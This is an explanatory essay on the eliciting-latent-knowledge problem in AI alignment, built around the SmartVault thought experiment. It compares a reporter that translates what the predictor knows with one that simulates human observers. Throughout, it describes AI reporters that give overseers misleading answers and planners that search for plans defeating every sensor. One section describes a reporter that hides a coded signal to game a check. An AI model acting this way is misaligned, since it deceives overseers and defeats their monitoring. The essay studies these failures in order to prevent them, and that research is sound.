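# Would an AI that reports what better-informed humans would conclude still be a human simulator?

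## The two reporters and the proposed standard

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. An AI system may work out facts that its human overseers cannot check, and the problem is how to train it to state those facts when asked. In one family of proposals, the system should give the answer that people would reach if they had more sensors, more time or more help. The question is whether a system that learns to do this is reporting what it has worked out or only imitating a better-informed human.

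### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center, defined the problem through the example of the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators (the parts a computer can move) that protects a diamond from thieves. People can watch the room through a camera, but they cannot work the actuators well enough to stop a clever thief, so they build an AI system to do it.

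The core of that system is a trained model called the predictor. It takes what the camera has shown so far and a sequence of actions the vault might take, and forecasts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the outcomes in forecast videos are good, and another model learns to predict their judgements. A planner then searches for an action sequence whose forecast gets a high score. Many of these sequences are far too complicated for anyone to follow, but people can still judge the resulting video.

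People judge each plan by its forecast video, so they can miss what happens in the room. One plan may keep the diamond safe, while another may let a thief swap it for a convincing fake or put a false picture in front of the camera. If the forecast videos look the same, the planner has no basis for choosing the plan that protects the diamond. The worst case is undetectable tampering, which leaves every reading available to the human looking normal.

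Even then, the predictor's internal computation must differ between the two plans. To forecast correctly that the camera will keep showing a diamond after the thief has left with the real one, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in that computation. Facts that the predictor uses to make its forecasts but does not state in its output are called latent knowledge. Christiano and colleagues give no formal definition of "knowledge", but their informal tests include whether some feature of the computation reliably tracks the fact and whether that feature improves the predictor's forecasts.

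The proposed remedy is to add a reporter, a second output branch on the same network, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" A truthful "no" would be enough for people to reject a plan, even if they never learned how the theft worked. In the discussion under the Alignment Research Center's *ARC's first technical report*, Cotra likewise says that the thief's technology may be beyond human understanding, but the fact that the diamond is gone is not. The hard part is training a reporter to answer "no" when the diamond is gone but the camera shows nothing wrong.

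### Two ways to answer a question

To see what a reporter might learn, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables with probabilities in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends on the first. The predictor fixes the variables for the first part of the video and for the actions, computes probabilities for everything else, and uses them to forecast the rest of the video. The human's net has different variables, such as where the diamond is. After seeing the whole video and the actions, the human infers the values of those variables and uses the relevant ones to answer the question.

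A direct translator works out the human's variables from the predictor's. Suppose the predictor has a variable for every point in space, recording what is there, while the human has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". The translator finds the point that holds the diamond and picks the human's value that covers that point. If the point is inside the pack, it reports that the robber has the diamond, whatever the camera shows.

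A human simulator uses only the first part of the video, the actions and the forecast for the rest of the video, and reasons from them as the human would. It answers with what a person would believe after watching that video, so its answer is wrong if the video would fool them.

*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* argues that the human simulator, despite what its name may suggest, need not aim to look good to people. On that account, the two reporters differ in structure. The translator gets its answer from the predictor's model of the world, while the simulator reasons for itself from the same inputs, with roughly the abilities of the people whose answers trained it.

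Christiano and colleagues also give a version precise enough to write as a program. It is set in Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which each cell lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive. The predictor models every cell. The humans of this world see only the number of live cells in large blocks, and they think in terms of objects, one of which has five live cells and drifts diagonally. Someone asks how probable it is that a given object is at a given place and time. Write w for a complete history of the grid and P(w) for the probability that the predictor gives it. The two reporters then compute:

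- direct translator: the sum over all w of P(w) × (1 if the object's cell pattern is at that place and time in w, otherwise 0)
- human simulator: the sum over all w of P(w) × (the probability a human would give to the object being there, after seeing only the counts that w produces)

Both formulas contain P(w), so both reporters use the predictor's state. But before drawing any conclusion, the simulator reduces each history to what a human could observe.

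Another of their examples shows how far apart the answers can be. A thief will take the diamond unless the vault stops him. Across plans in general, there is a 1% chance that the vault stops him and a 1% chance that it tampers with the sensors so that all looks well. Some plans include a particular step that looks harmless, perhaps reading one memory location over and over, but in fact helps to corrupt the camera. For those plans, the predictor puts tampering at 49% and a real defence at 1%, so the diamond looks safe in about half of its forecasts. A human who notices the step but misses its significance still thinks the two explanations equally likely, so the simulator splits the 50% evenly, with 25% for tampering and 25% for a safe diamond. The translator gives the predictor's own figures of 49% and 1%.

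### Notation

Let z be the predictor's internal state for a given forecast. An observing condition c specifies the sensors, thinking time and assistance available to the human who judges. Under c, the predictor forecasts the readings o_c(z), and J_c(q, o_c(z)) is the answer the human would give to question q from those readings. The overseers' actual condition is a, and b is some richer condition. T(q, z) is the answer that z itself supports.

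| Reporter | Answer to question q |
|---|---|
| Human simulator | J_a(q, o_a(z)) |
| Better human simulator | J_b(q, o_b(z)) |
| Direct translator | T(q, z) |

T is the least well defined of these symbols. Christiano and colleagues admit they have no precise way to specify the functions a translator should apply, or even to say why such functions should exist. They tentatively suppose that the predictor's net and the human's net each predict well because each corresponds to reality in some way, and that translation chains the two correspondences together. In the Game of Life, T is clear because each object in the human's model matches a known pattern of cells. In the SmartVault, T is clear enough for a question about a missing diamond.

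### Why the training labels do not separate them

The obvious way to train a reporter is to use only cases that people understand. A weak AI runs the vault, and any tampering it attempts is crude enough for people to see. They label the answers and hope that the reporter will still answer correctly when a stronger AI makes plans that nobody can follow.

The human is right in every such case, so J_a(q, o_a(z)) and T(q, z) are the same answer. The two reporters therefore have exactly the same loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, and the data don't favor either one. Which reporter training produces depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a training method to settle on some functions over others when several fit the data equally well.

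That bias may sometimes favour the translator, because a simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while a translator needs only a dictionary between two sets of concepts. But the dictionary can grow very large. In the Game of Life, the translator must store the full cell pattern for each object, so its description grows in step with the number of cells. The rules humans use to predict how objects behave grow more slowly. If the objects are big enough, the simulator becomes the simpler function, and a training method that favours simplicity would pick it.

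All of this assumes flawless labels. Suppose instead that people make a systematic mistake on a small fraction ε of the training questions, for instance because a certain kind of reflection always fools them. The labels are human judgements, so they equal J_a(q, o_a(z)) on those questions too. The simulator reproduces the mistake and loses nothing; the translator gives the true answer and the training process marks it wrong. The translator's error rate is ε and the simulator's is zero. However small ε is, the data now point towards the simulator, and only a bias in the other direction could make up the difference. (Random slips are another matter, since neither reporter can foresee them.)

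How serious this is depends on how rare people can make such mistakes. Christiano and colleagues think several ways of reducing them are promising: penalising only answers that a human confidently judges worse than an alternative, having an AI critic point out how a label might be wrong, and rechecking the examples that most influence the result. If 10,000 examples were enough to train the reporter, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would be low enough, but a billion examples would require a rate nearer one in a billion. They set the issue aside for most of their analysis because even perfect labels would not break the tie. They cite an earlier discussion of much the same problem by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who put more emphasis on data quality.

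### The standard and its two uses

If the problem is that overseers see too little, a natural response is to let them see more. Under the counterfactual observation standard, the right answer to q is what humans would conclude under a better observing condition b, which might add cameras, years of study or AI advisers. In symbols, the right answer is J_b(q, o_b(z)). People can use this standard in two ways, and an objection to one use does not always apply to the other.

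One use of the standard is as a training target. The developers obtain or estimate the answers of humans in condition b and reward the reporter for matching them. This removes some of the old ambiguity, because the ordinary human simulator now loses reward wherever the actual humans are wrong and the better-placed ones are right, while the translator does not. But the better human simulator does not lose reward there either. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes such a simulator for the case of extra sensors, which forecasts all their readings and outputs what a human would infer from the complete set. The argument about mistakes also still applies. Where humans in condition b are wrong, matching their labels rewards the reporter that shares the error. The target can therefore distinguish a better human simulator from a direct translator only on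 questions where J_b(q, o_b(z)) and T(q, z) differ, and on those questions it rewards the simulator.

The standard's other use is to define the correct answer without specifying how to train a system. Xu comes close to this use in the comments on the Alignment Research Center's announcement. He writes that the system should answer as a human would who knew what was really going on, which he explains as "the answer they would give if the sensors are 'working as intended'". As a definition, the standard could be sound even if every attempt to train on it produced a simulator. A direct translator might satisfy the definition on every question without ever computing what a human would say. Someone who rejects the definition might also still train on J_b because better-informed people are more often right. The definition is disputed in another reply in the same discussion, on the grounds that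 the diamond's presence can be unambiguous even if no human action could ever reveal it.

### Possible failures and likely ones

Christiano and colleagues test training strategies through a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a strategy, and the breaker describes a world in which it might fail. The builder then says which reporter the strategy should produce in that world, and the breaker responds with a bad reporter that would do just as well in training. The builder can argue that the breaker's world is inconsistent or that training would still find the good reporter. If neither argument works, the builder starts again with a new strategy. To win, the breaker must show that the system understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that the system knows the answer is wrong.

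The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* announced a contest that offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a strategy the known counterexamples did not defeat. It also gives breakers a general recipe for finding counterexamples, which is to assume that you get what you train for. If a strategy minimises some loss, the breaker imagines a model that picks its answers to minimise exactly that loss. For the counterfactual observation standard, that model is the better human simulator.

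None of this estimates how often the bad reporter would appear. A Bayes net is a crude simplification of a neural network, but Christiano and colleagues accept it as a test case because a predictor might work that way at least some of the time, "regardless of how likely that is". They want methods that keep working however capable the systems become, because a method that works at human level might fail soon after systems pass that level, with little warning. The Alignment Research Center claims only that the failures in its later counterexamples are possible, and says it is not trying to estimate their probability.

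A strategy that loses the game may therefore still be worth using. Christiano and colleagues say that if someone handed them a powerful AI with little time to prepare, they would train many reporters by different methods, including several that their own counterexamples defeat. They would treat a plan as dangerous if even one of the reporters reported tampering.

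## Giving the human more sensors

The simplest way to help an overseer observe more is to install more sensors. A thief who puts a false picture in front of the camera may still shake the floor, make a noise or walk past a second camera. Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to set up many independent sensors, such as cameras that watch one another. They count a person who visits the vault and writes a report as one more sensor. But they do not want to rely on this, because a capable enough system might find a plan that defeats every sensor. It could, for example, incapacitate the visitor and write the report itself. They also do not want people to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system whose job is to guard it.

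Sometimes a new instrument settles a question. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Neptune. The planet's existence and position were at first latent, meaning that astronomers could only infer them, which they did from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Then, in September 1846, Johann Galle observed the planet through a telescope. Developers can likewise make more variables observable by adding sensors, and then give better feedback in training, though Friedl and colleagues expect that some facts of interest will always stay hidden. Neptune did not react to the telescope, but the vault's planner picks its actions based on what the sensors will show, so a new sensor can change which plans it picks.

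The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a case that shows the effect of a better instrument. A robber raises a screen in front of the camera, and the screen plays a film of the room with the diamond in place. The screen takes one second to go up on the first attempt, and each later attempt takes half as long as the one before. The camera catches the screen going up on the first nine attempts, but on the tenth the screen rises between two frames. The direct translator answers "gone" all ten times. The human simulator answers "gone" for the first nine and "safe" for the tenth, although the tenth theft is almost the same as the ninth.

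With a camera that records four times as many frames per second, attempts ten and eleven become visible, and the simulator's answer switches at attempt twelve instead. The simulator still goes wrong, but at a later attempt. Its answer is J_b(q, o_b(z)), so any two situations that give the same readings o_b(z) get the same answer. Adding sensors reduces the number of such pairs.

### Sensors hidden from the predictor

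John Maxwell, responding to the 2021 report, proposed two ways to make extra sensors more useful. In the first, developers install a second set of instruments, such as more cameras, microphones or seismographs. They never ask the predictor to forecast these instruments' readings, but they show them to the person who labels the training answers. If the camera records a looped film but the seismograph records footsteps, the labeler marks the answer "gone". An ordinary human simulator, which works from the camera alone, gets that case wrong and loses reward.

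The Alignment Research Center replies that training may simply produce a better human simulator. In the comments on the Alignment Research Center's post, Maxwell writes out the function that would do this. Let A be the action sequence, S1 the readings of the known camera and S2 the readings of the hidden sensor. H2(A, S1, S2) is what a human would believe after seeing all three, and P_S2(A, S1) is a forecast of the hidden readings. The troublesome reporter is then

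H1′(A, S1) = H2(A, S1, P_S2(A, S1)).

This reporter never receives the hidden readings, but if it predicts them accurately, it matches every label, including those the camera-only simulator got wrong.

The extra cost may be small. Both simulators need a model of how people reason, and they can use the same one. The better simulator adds only a forecast of some further readings, and much of the information for that forecast may already be in the predictor's state. A predictor that has worked out that a thief will cross the room behind a looped film has most of what it needs to work out that the floor will shake. (It may lack details that matter to a seismograph and not to a camera. In that case the forecast costs more.)

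To forecast the hidden sensors, the model needs some information about which ones exist. The Alignment Research Center gives two easy ways to get it. The model might detect the sensors directly, perhaps because one is in view of the camera, or it might learn enough about the developers' past actions to predict where they put them. If a microphone near the door is likely but not certain, the model can still forecast what it would record and include the result in what the imagined human hears.

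The labels are a further clue. Whenever the camera shows a diamond and the label says "gone", the labeller must have had other evidence. If those labels appear whenever someone walks heavily near the pedestal, but never when a thief lowers himself from the ceiling, that evidence probably comes from an instrument in the floor. Training rewards the reporter for learning this pattern even if nobody mentions a seismograph in the data.

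Maxwell answers that the operators control the system's data. If all the data behind the vault's policy predates the new sensors, the policy is unlikely to take those particular sensors into account, and the operators can also leave out records of their own actions. This is a good argument for a sensor used only to check the finished system. It does not help with a reporter trained on the new labels, because those labels exist only after someone has installed the sensor and looked at it.

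He also suggests removing knowledge of a whole type of sensor from the system. The hope is that a model ignorant of what humans can detect would have to assume that they might detect anything. Someone replying in the same comments on the Alignment Research Center's post called this a substantive change but doubted that it would work on an intelligent model. It's hard to know a lot about human civilisation without knowing that people can build microphones. Even an ignorant model can tell that a microphone fits with everything else it knows about physics and people, while an invisible, untouchable camera does not. A cautious model could therefore allow for microphones and still ignore the kind of observer that would make honesty the only safe answer.

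One of Maxwell's repairs, which he describes as half-baked, is meant to remove the planner's reason to deceive the hidden sensor. Developers first train a function F2(A, S1, S2) on cases where the hidden sensor (S2) contradicts the camera (S1) and the correct label matches S2. F2 learns to rely on S2 for anything that happens near it. When developers score plans, they replace the real S2 with a fixed recording in which nothing happens. A plan can't raise its score by fooling S2, because the score doesn't depend on the real S2.

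This leaves S2 undisturbed for a later check, but stops it from improving the choice of plans. A theft that would have shaken the floor gets the same score as if the floor had stayed still. Since F2 has learned to give the hidden sensor more weight than the camera, a recording with nothing unusual in it might even make F2 miss a theft that the camera shows. The planner is no longer pushed towards stealthier thefts, but it may well let through more of the clumsy ones.

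### Sensors that exist only as a description

Maxwell's second proposal avoids having to install every sensor people want to consult. Developers place sensors at random, record their readings, and train a model called Predict+ to predict a sensor's reading from a description of it. In a simple version, the description is six numbers, three for position and three for the direction the sensor faces. After training, people can enter any position. The human then judges each plan using predicted readings from hundreds of sensors that nobody has built, and a deceptive plan would have to go undetected by all of them.

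The difficulty is that every description in the training data belongs to a real sensor. Two different questions therefore have the same answer throughout training:

- What would a sensor matching this description record if it were in the vault?
- What will the dataset contain, given that someone typed this description into it?

The developers want Predict+ to learn to answer the first question. Suppose that after training they ask for the recording from a microphone in the north corner, and the camera shows that the corner is bare. A model that learned to answer the second question instead would have good evidence that there is no such microphone, so it could infer from the description only that something odd is going on, perhaps a typing error or a test. It would then predict what a file would contain in those circumstances, which might be static, silence or something a technician made up.

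The Alignment Research Center thinks this could well be the most natural behaviour for a predictor that understands the world well. To give the intended answer, the predictor would have to reason about a situation it knows to be false, which no other question in its training required. Forcing it to assume the sensor exists could go wrong too. If the camera shows a bare corner and the predictor must assume there is a microphone there, it might conclude that the camera is faulty or that an intruder has hidden the microphone, and then forecast the sounds of a break-in.

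In the comments on the Alignment Research Center's post, Maxwell says that asking for a missing sensor's recording would probably fail in an obvious way. If the AI returned static, people could see that it was useless, whereas a human simulator's wrong answer looks just like a right one. This is less reassuring if the AI invents a plausible recording instead.

He then proposes to teach the intended behaviour with doctored data. A camera films an empty vault while turning through a full circle. Staff then mount a microphone on the wall and repeat the turn, recording both video and sound. The training example pairs the first film, in which the wall is bare, with the sound from the second run. A model that predicts no recording because the microphone is missing gets this example wrong.

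A longer procedure deals with tampering. A robotic arm damages a microphone so that it no longer picks up footsteps. Staff replace it with an identical one, and someone walks underneath. They then splice together a single recording with the original sound up to the damage, a signal reading "TAMPERING ACTIVE" while the arm is at work, and the footsteps from the new microphone afterwards. They cut the part where they replace the microphone out of the film. To do well on this example, the model has to predict the warning and then the footsteps, as if the damage had not lasted.

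The reply is that the model may learn to predict whatever process produced the data, which here is a technician who knows about the tampering and splices in a warning. If a plan involves tampering that no technician could recognise, a forecast of the technician's file contains no warning. Training on the doctored examples can't separate that forecast from the intended one, because the technicians understood all the tampering in them. The reply's conclusion is that training a model to report what an ideal sensor would show runs into much the same problem as training it to report what is actually happening.

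Even a Predict+ that handles missing sensors perfectly might not expose a theft. Suppose a plan searches the vault for sensors and tampers with each one it finds, and someone asks what a microphone on the north wall would have recorded. If the microphone had been there, the plan would have found it and fed it false sound. The Alignment Research Center observes that the false sound may therefore be the correct answer. The question doesn't specify whether the plan can react to the imagined sensor, but the plan could react to a physical sensor in the vault.

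Maxwell has a wording that removes this ambiguity. Instead of asking what a camera at some point would see, one can ask about the light itself. If the light passing through a pinhole at these coordinates fell on a plane at those coordinates, and someone digitised the pattern in the format of a certain make of camera, what would the file contain? No camera is present for the plan to find, so the question is about the room as the plan leaves it. As a definition of the right reading, this is a clear improvement. It does less for training, since people must still get the correct files from somewhere, and for the cases they cannot see through they have none. (Nor would it help against machinery that makes the room itself look right to any instrument.)

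Recent work with language models suggests that a model can sometimes respond sensibly to an observer it has only read about. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) gave a small language model one-digit addition problems, each with a user's proposed answer, and used reinforcement learning to train it to say whether the answer was right. The prompt included a label for the evaluator's suggestibility, s, which ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 during training. When the user's answer was wrong, the model earned 1 point for rejecting it and s points for accepting it. After training, the model was given prompts with an evaluator whose suggestibility was zero, a value it had not seen in training.

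With this label, the model accepted 21.6% of the wrong answers. Models trained without labels accepted 47.9%, and models trained with randomly shuffled labels accepted 47.6%, so the gain came from what the labels meant. But the gain was unreliable, since in three of the nine runs the model kept the original model's habit of agreeing with the user. A second experiment trained a model on articles labelled with one of four political slants, then asked it for an "unbiased" one. It gave even-handed answers 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% without labels, but the original model, before any training on slanted articles, did so 82.0% of the time.

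These tasks are much easier than Predict+. Evaluators with s below 1 already rewarded the truth more, so the model had practised on fairly strict judges before it was given a perfectly strict one. A strict judge is also easy to imagine, and nothing in the prompt contradicts it the way a bare corner contradicts a microphone. Because a strict judge of one-digit sums is always right, the result can't show whether the model reported its own sum or predicted the judge's verdict.

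### A thousand plans

In an invented example, developers collect 1,000 plans for the vault. In 900 of them, the diamond stays safe. In the other 100, a thief takes it while the camera plays a loop of old footage. The developers then put a scale under the floor. The thief disturbs the scale in 80 of the thefts, but in the other 20 the plan defeats the scale as well.

The predictor detects 98 of the 100 thefts. The two it misses are among the 20 that defeat the scale. It correctly forecasts normal readings for those two, but only because it wrongly predicts that the diamond is safe. The example also assumes that people answer "gone" whenever a reading looks wrong, and that neither they nor the predictor raises false alarms.

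| Reporter | Thefts missed | Missed thefts that the predictor recognises | Missed thefts that the predictor also gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human simulator, camera only | 100 | 98 | 2 |
| Better human simulator, camera and scale | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Direct translator | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The scale removes four-fifths of the simulator's errors, a large gain for one instrument. It also makes the training labels penalize the translator less. When people label the plans from the camera alone, they answer "safe" every time, and the translator's answers differ from theirs on 98 plans. With the scale, they answer "gone" on 80 plans, and the translator's answers differ on only 18. The camera-only simulator now gets 80 labels wrong. But the simulator of people who have the scale matches all 1,000 labels, so it still has the lowest loss.

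Friedl and colleagues prove a general result of this kind about "evaluation simulators", systems that answer with the evaluator's best guess, whether or not the evaluator is human. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, then every robustly capable system is an evaluation simulator and not an honest one. The 18 mislabelled thefts are learnable mistakes, because a system can learn that people answer "safe" whenever a plan beats both instruments. But a "robustly capable" system gets the best possible score on the training objective under every change of circumstances. Real training guarantees nothing like that, so the theorem describes only what perfect optimisation of those labels would produce.

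Suppose the developers get lucky and remove all 20 undetected thefts from the training set without knowing which ones they are, so that every remaining label is correct. Friedl and colleagues have a second theorem for this case. If the evaluator would be wrong in any circumstances outside training, a training method that is indifferent between robustly capable systems may still produce the evaluation simulator. This result is weaker because it establishes only a possibility, with no probability attached, and it doesn't cover a method biased towards translation, which would not be indifferent. Extra sensors reduce the circumstances in which the evaluator is wrong, but the developers would have to eliminate every such circumstance to escape the theorem by sensors alone.

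### Letting a planner search

So far the plans have come from a fixed list. If a planner picked at random from the plans that each reporter passes, the diamond would be gone 10% of the time with the camera-only simulator (100 of 1,000 plans), about 2.2% of the time with the better simulator (20 of 920) and about 0.2% of the time with the translator (2 of 902). But the vault's planner searches for the plan that scores best, and that affects the two kinds of error differently.

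The better simulator rejects a plan that steals the diamond and jolts the scale. The search then tries a variant that freezes the scale's display before the thief steps on the scale. The predictor predicts that the display will not move, the simulated human concludes that nobody has been there, and the plan passes. The predictor still represents the theft, and the search can use its forecasts to find variants that will deceive the human before anyone carries one out. So the 20 undetected thefts in the list don't show how often the planner will choose one. If the actuators can freeze a display but can't stop a skilled thief, deceptive plans may be the only ones that pass.

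The translator rejects the same variant, because the predictor's state still represents the diamond leaving the vault even when the display is frozen. A theft can pass only if the predictor's state wrongly represents it as a safe plan. Nothing in that state marks the plan as a theft, so the search has no information for targeting such thefts.

The search can still land by chance on plans that the predictor mistakes for safe ones, and in some cases it will do so often. If we change the invented example so that only 1 plan in 1,000 protects the diamond, and the predictor still mistakes 2% of thefts for safe plans, about 20 of the 999 thefts pass, along with the one good plan. A planner that picks at random from those 21 loses the diamond about 95% of the time, even though its reporter is perfectly honest. Selecting for plans that look safe also selects for plans the predictor is wrong about,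 and this matters most when good plans are rare.

Improving the predictor reduces the translator's errors, because the predictor makes fewer mistakes about where the diamond is. But it can increase the better human simulator's errors, because the predictor forecasts more accurately which thefts will leave both instruments looking normal. The simulator's errors go down only if the human gets more or better evidence.

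For Christiano and colleagues, a wrong answer counts against a training strategy only if the system has the knowledge to answer correctly. By this test, the better simulator's 18 wrong answers are failures to elicit knowledge, and the translator's two are ordinary mistakes. Friedl and colleagues draw the same distinction by defining an answer as truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it gives the value that the system's own model rates most probable. The translator's "safe" answers about the two thefts that the predictor doesn't recognise are honest but not truthful, while the better simulator's answers about the other 18 are neither.

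### What extra sensors are still good for

The scale is still worth buying. It cuts the thefts that get past people from 100 to 20, even if no one ever succeeds in training a translator. If a third instrument also failed in one theft out of five, independently of the scale, four thefts would remain, and a fourth instrument of the same quality would leave fewer than one on average.

Those figures depend on the failures being independent, but a planner that scores its plans against all the instruments will favour plans that defeat them together. If every reading passes through one computer, altering that computer defeats all the instruments at once. Separate wiring, different physical principles and cameras pointed at the other instruments make such plans harder to find. Christiano and colleagues call this kind of success at best "an empirical contingency", but adding sensors may still work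 well for the systems people have now. Experiments can measure how much several sensors help in practice.

A sensor can also test a finished system if the developers keep it secret. They leave the scale out of the predictor's data, the labels and the planner's score, and read it only after the system has started to run the vault. Because the search never favored plans for keeping the scale still, a theft in the invented example would disturb it about 80% of the time, and three thefts in a row would all escape notice about 0.8% of the time. If the reporter answers "safe" and the scale registers a thief, the developers know that something is wrong, though they can't tell from one such reading whether the predictor was mistaken or the reporter left out what the predictor had represented.

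One commenter on the Alignment Research Center's post suggests that secret sensors, together with measures to protect the overseers' own judgement, might be an easier goal than solving ELK in general, but adds that they have not thought about it much. A plan that disables every instrument it finds in the building would disable the secret one too, unless the developers had hidden it well. The sensor also becomes less useful if developers use it to guide training. If they retrain the system each time the scale gives an alarm and stop when the alarms stop, they have selected a system that does not set off the scale's alarm, whether or not it protects the diamond. To test that system properly, they would need another sensor, preferably of a different kind and in a different place.

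## Giving the human more time to reason

People can miss a theft that their instruments recorded because they never thought of the trick the thief used. More time to reason, or a conversation with whoever made the plan, might help them even if another camera would not. Both let people reason better with the concepts they already have. Teaching them new concepts is a separate proposal with its own problems.

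### Labels from the person who planned it

Christiano and colleagues suggest getting the training labels from the planner. A trusted human works the vault's actuators by hand and tries to fool the people watching. The operator then labels what happened. An operator who has just hacked the camera knows it, so the labels can be right even when everyone watching would be wrong.

Suppose a person could think of 100 software vulnerabilities in the camera by looking for them. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and builds a plan around number 9. An observer of the same ability checks for numbers 12, 17 and 90, sees no sign of them, and concludes that nobody tampered with anything. The observer could understand the plan if the operator explained it, but didn't think to check for number 9.

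Knowing the plan can help more than any realistic amount of thinking time. For example, someone who writes a message and encrypts it knows what it says, while an equally clever person who sees only the encrypted text may never work it out.

An ordinary human simulator imitates the observer, so it answers "safe" and loses reward. The direct translator answers "gone", provided the predictor has recognised the tampering. (Now and then an operator may find a trick that fools the predictor as well, and then the translator loses reward too.)

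### A reporter that checks everything

The operator knows more than the observer about this plan, but both think in the same concepts. A reporter that used the video and the actions to compute the exact probability of every variable in the human's Bayes net would resemble an observer who checks all 100 vulnerabilities and sees that number 9 fits. The reporter would match the operator's labels without translating anything.

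Exact inference on that scale is impossible in practice, as the encrypted message shows. Christiano and colleagues therefore settle on a counterexample in which the reporter does the best inference it can in the human's net. They argue that this reporter matches the labels as well as the translator does, so no training example favours the translator. If the predictor correctly forecasts a normal-looking video, it must have identified the vulnerability, and a reporter doing its best inference with human concepts should be able to identify it too. If the predictor missed the vulnerability, the translator answers "safe" and loses reward, just as this reporter does.

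The argument is weakest in its step from the predictor to the reporter. The reporter might need far more computation than the predictor did to find the vulnerability, and penalizing computation might be a way to exploit that difference.

Best-effort inference still can't find an attack that the human has no concepts for. Christiano and colleagues imagine a vault AI that knows something about transistors that people don't, and uses it to corrupt the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless to people. A person could consider all 100 vulnerabilities, and every combination of them, without finding this attack.

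| What happened to the diamond's camera | Simulated observer | Best-effort inference in the human's net | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy tampering that the observer spots | "gone" | "gone" | "gone" |
| Vulnerability 9, which the observer overlooks | "safe" | "gone" | "gone" |
| The transistor attack | "safe" | "safe" | "gone" |
| A trick that the predictor misses too | "safe" | "safe" | "safe" |

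Operators can't supply correct labels for the transistor attack, because they don't know about it either. An operator might take the right actions by accident, but would then be as surprised as the observer. A reporter that predicts the operator's answer may therefore predict what someone unaware of the attack would say. Christiano and colleagues admit that such an accident is too improbable to be the best explanation of the actions. The best explanation may be worse, for instance that someone has assassinated the operator and a more intelligent AI is now making the decisions. They still find it very plausible that a reporter would generalise to predicting the surprised operator's answer, since its training included nothing so improbable.

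### More and more careful judges

Some entrants in the Alignment Research Center's prize contest proposed training on the judgements of a series of overseers, each more careful than the last or with more time for scientific inquiry. Call the nth overseer's judgement H(n). The proposal assumes that H(n) is correct once n is large enough. Developers would train the reporter on H(1) up to H(N) and hope that it extrapolates from these to the correct answers.

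The reporter may not get as far as translation. Simulating some H(M), with M larger than N, may be simpler and faster than translating, even though H(M) still misses some tampering. In the camera example, suppose the most careful person in the training data checks 60 vulnerabilities. A reporter that simulates someone who checks 80 will fit all the correct labels but miss the other 20 vulnerabilities.

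Developers could tag each label with its n and require the reporter to copy the mistakes of the less careful judges. No single H(M) would fit that data, so the reporter would have to learn how judgement changes with n. But the easiest way to learn this may be to model the process that produces the labels, and that process will never produce a label from a person who has thought for a million years. Given that tag, the reporter may treat it as a data error, much as a predictor might when asked about a microphone that isn't there.

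### Questions whose answers the human already knows

An operator can label only plans that people are able to carry out. Abram Demski's prize-winning entry tries to remove that limit by changing the predictor's internal state instead of the vault. As the Alignment Research Center describes it, the procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. Take a case from the data and let a human question the reporter about it.
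2. Choose a different answer to one of the questions, such as "gone" where the reporter answered "safe".
3. Find the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter give the new answer.
4. Recompute everything in the predictor that depends on what has changed.
5. Ask the reporter further questions about the new state, and have the human judge whether the answers are plausible.

The human now knows something about the case that they couldn't learn from the video, however long they studied it, because they specified it themselves. Suppose the human requests a stolen diamond and an unchanged video. A plain human simulator can't change its answer to "gone" while the forecast readings stay the same. If the search alters the readings to get the new answer, it may introduce side effects that a theft would not have, and the human can penalise them. With the direct translator, the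 search can change the part of the state that represents the diamond without changing the video.

One objection is that the change may be very hard to make. The procedure works best if each answer depends on a small, fixed set of the predictor's variables. A predictor might instead store its beliefs as a list of sentences in some internal language, adding each one wherever there is room. The fact about the diamond would then be in a different place in every case, and a genuine change might require many scattered edits.

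The Alignment Research Center's other counterexample is a reporter that cheats by treating one part of the predictor's state as a signal. As long as the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates a human as usual. If something has altered the signal, the reporter decodes the alteration as an instruction, such as "suppose the diamond is gone", and simulates a human who has been told to suppose that. Altering the signal is a much smaller change than building a believable theft into the predictor's model, so the search for the smallest change will find it first. All the later answers then look plausible because they come from a simulation of someone reasoning about the case the human asked for.

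Adding random noise to the altered state might destroy the message, but the reporter could repeat the message in many places. Noise may also do more harm to a translator, which depends on the real details of the state. Developers could also have a second reporter answer the questions, hoping that it doesn't use the same code. That fails if reporters trained in similar ways learn similar codes.

### Charging for length

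If several reporters fit the same labels, developers can try to make the bad ones more expensive. They add a penalty to the training objective:

total loss = loss on the questions + λ × penalty

Here λ is the weight on the penalty. If the labels are perfect, the reporter with the smaller penalty wins however small λ is. But if people mislabel a fraction ε of the questions in a way the simulator can copy, the translator's correct answers to those questions are marked wrong. If each answer marked wrong has a loss of 1, and the penalties on the simulator and the translator are K_S and K_T, the translator wins only when λ(K_S − K_T) is greater than ε. Developers can't simply raise λ until this holds, because at some point a reporter does better by giving answers that keep the penalty low than by giving good ones.

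A complexity penalty increases with the length of the reporter's description. As the Game of Life example showed, the translator's dictionary can be longer than a full model of human reasoning. Christiano and colleagues consider training a separate reporter for each narrow type of question, or even for one question, so that the dictionary needs only a few entries while the simulator still needs the whole human model. But a single entry can be enormous, because to count the people in a room, a translator might have to work up from fields to atoms, molecules and solid bodies before it reached anything a human would call a person. The simulator may also be able to reuse the predictor's model of human behaviour, although Christiano and colleagues think it could be the simpler reporter even without doing so.

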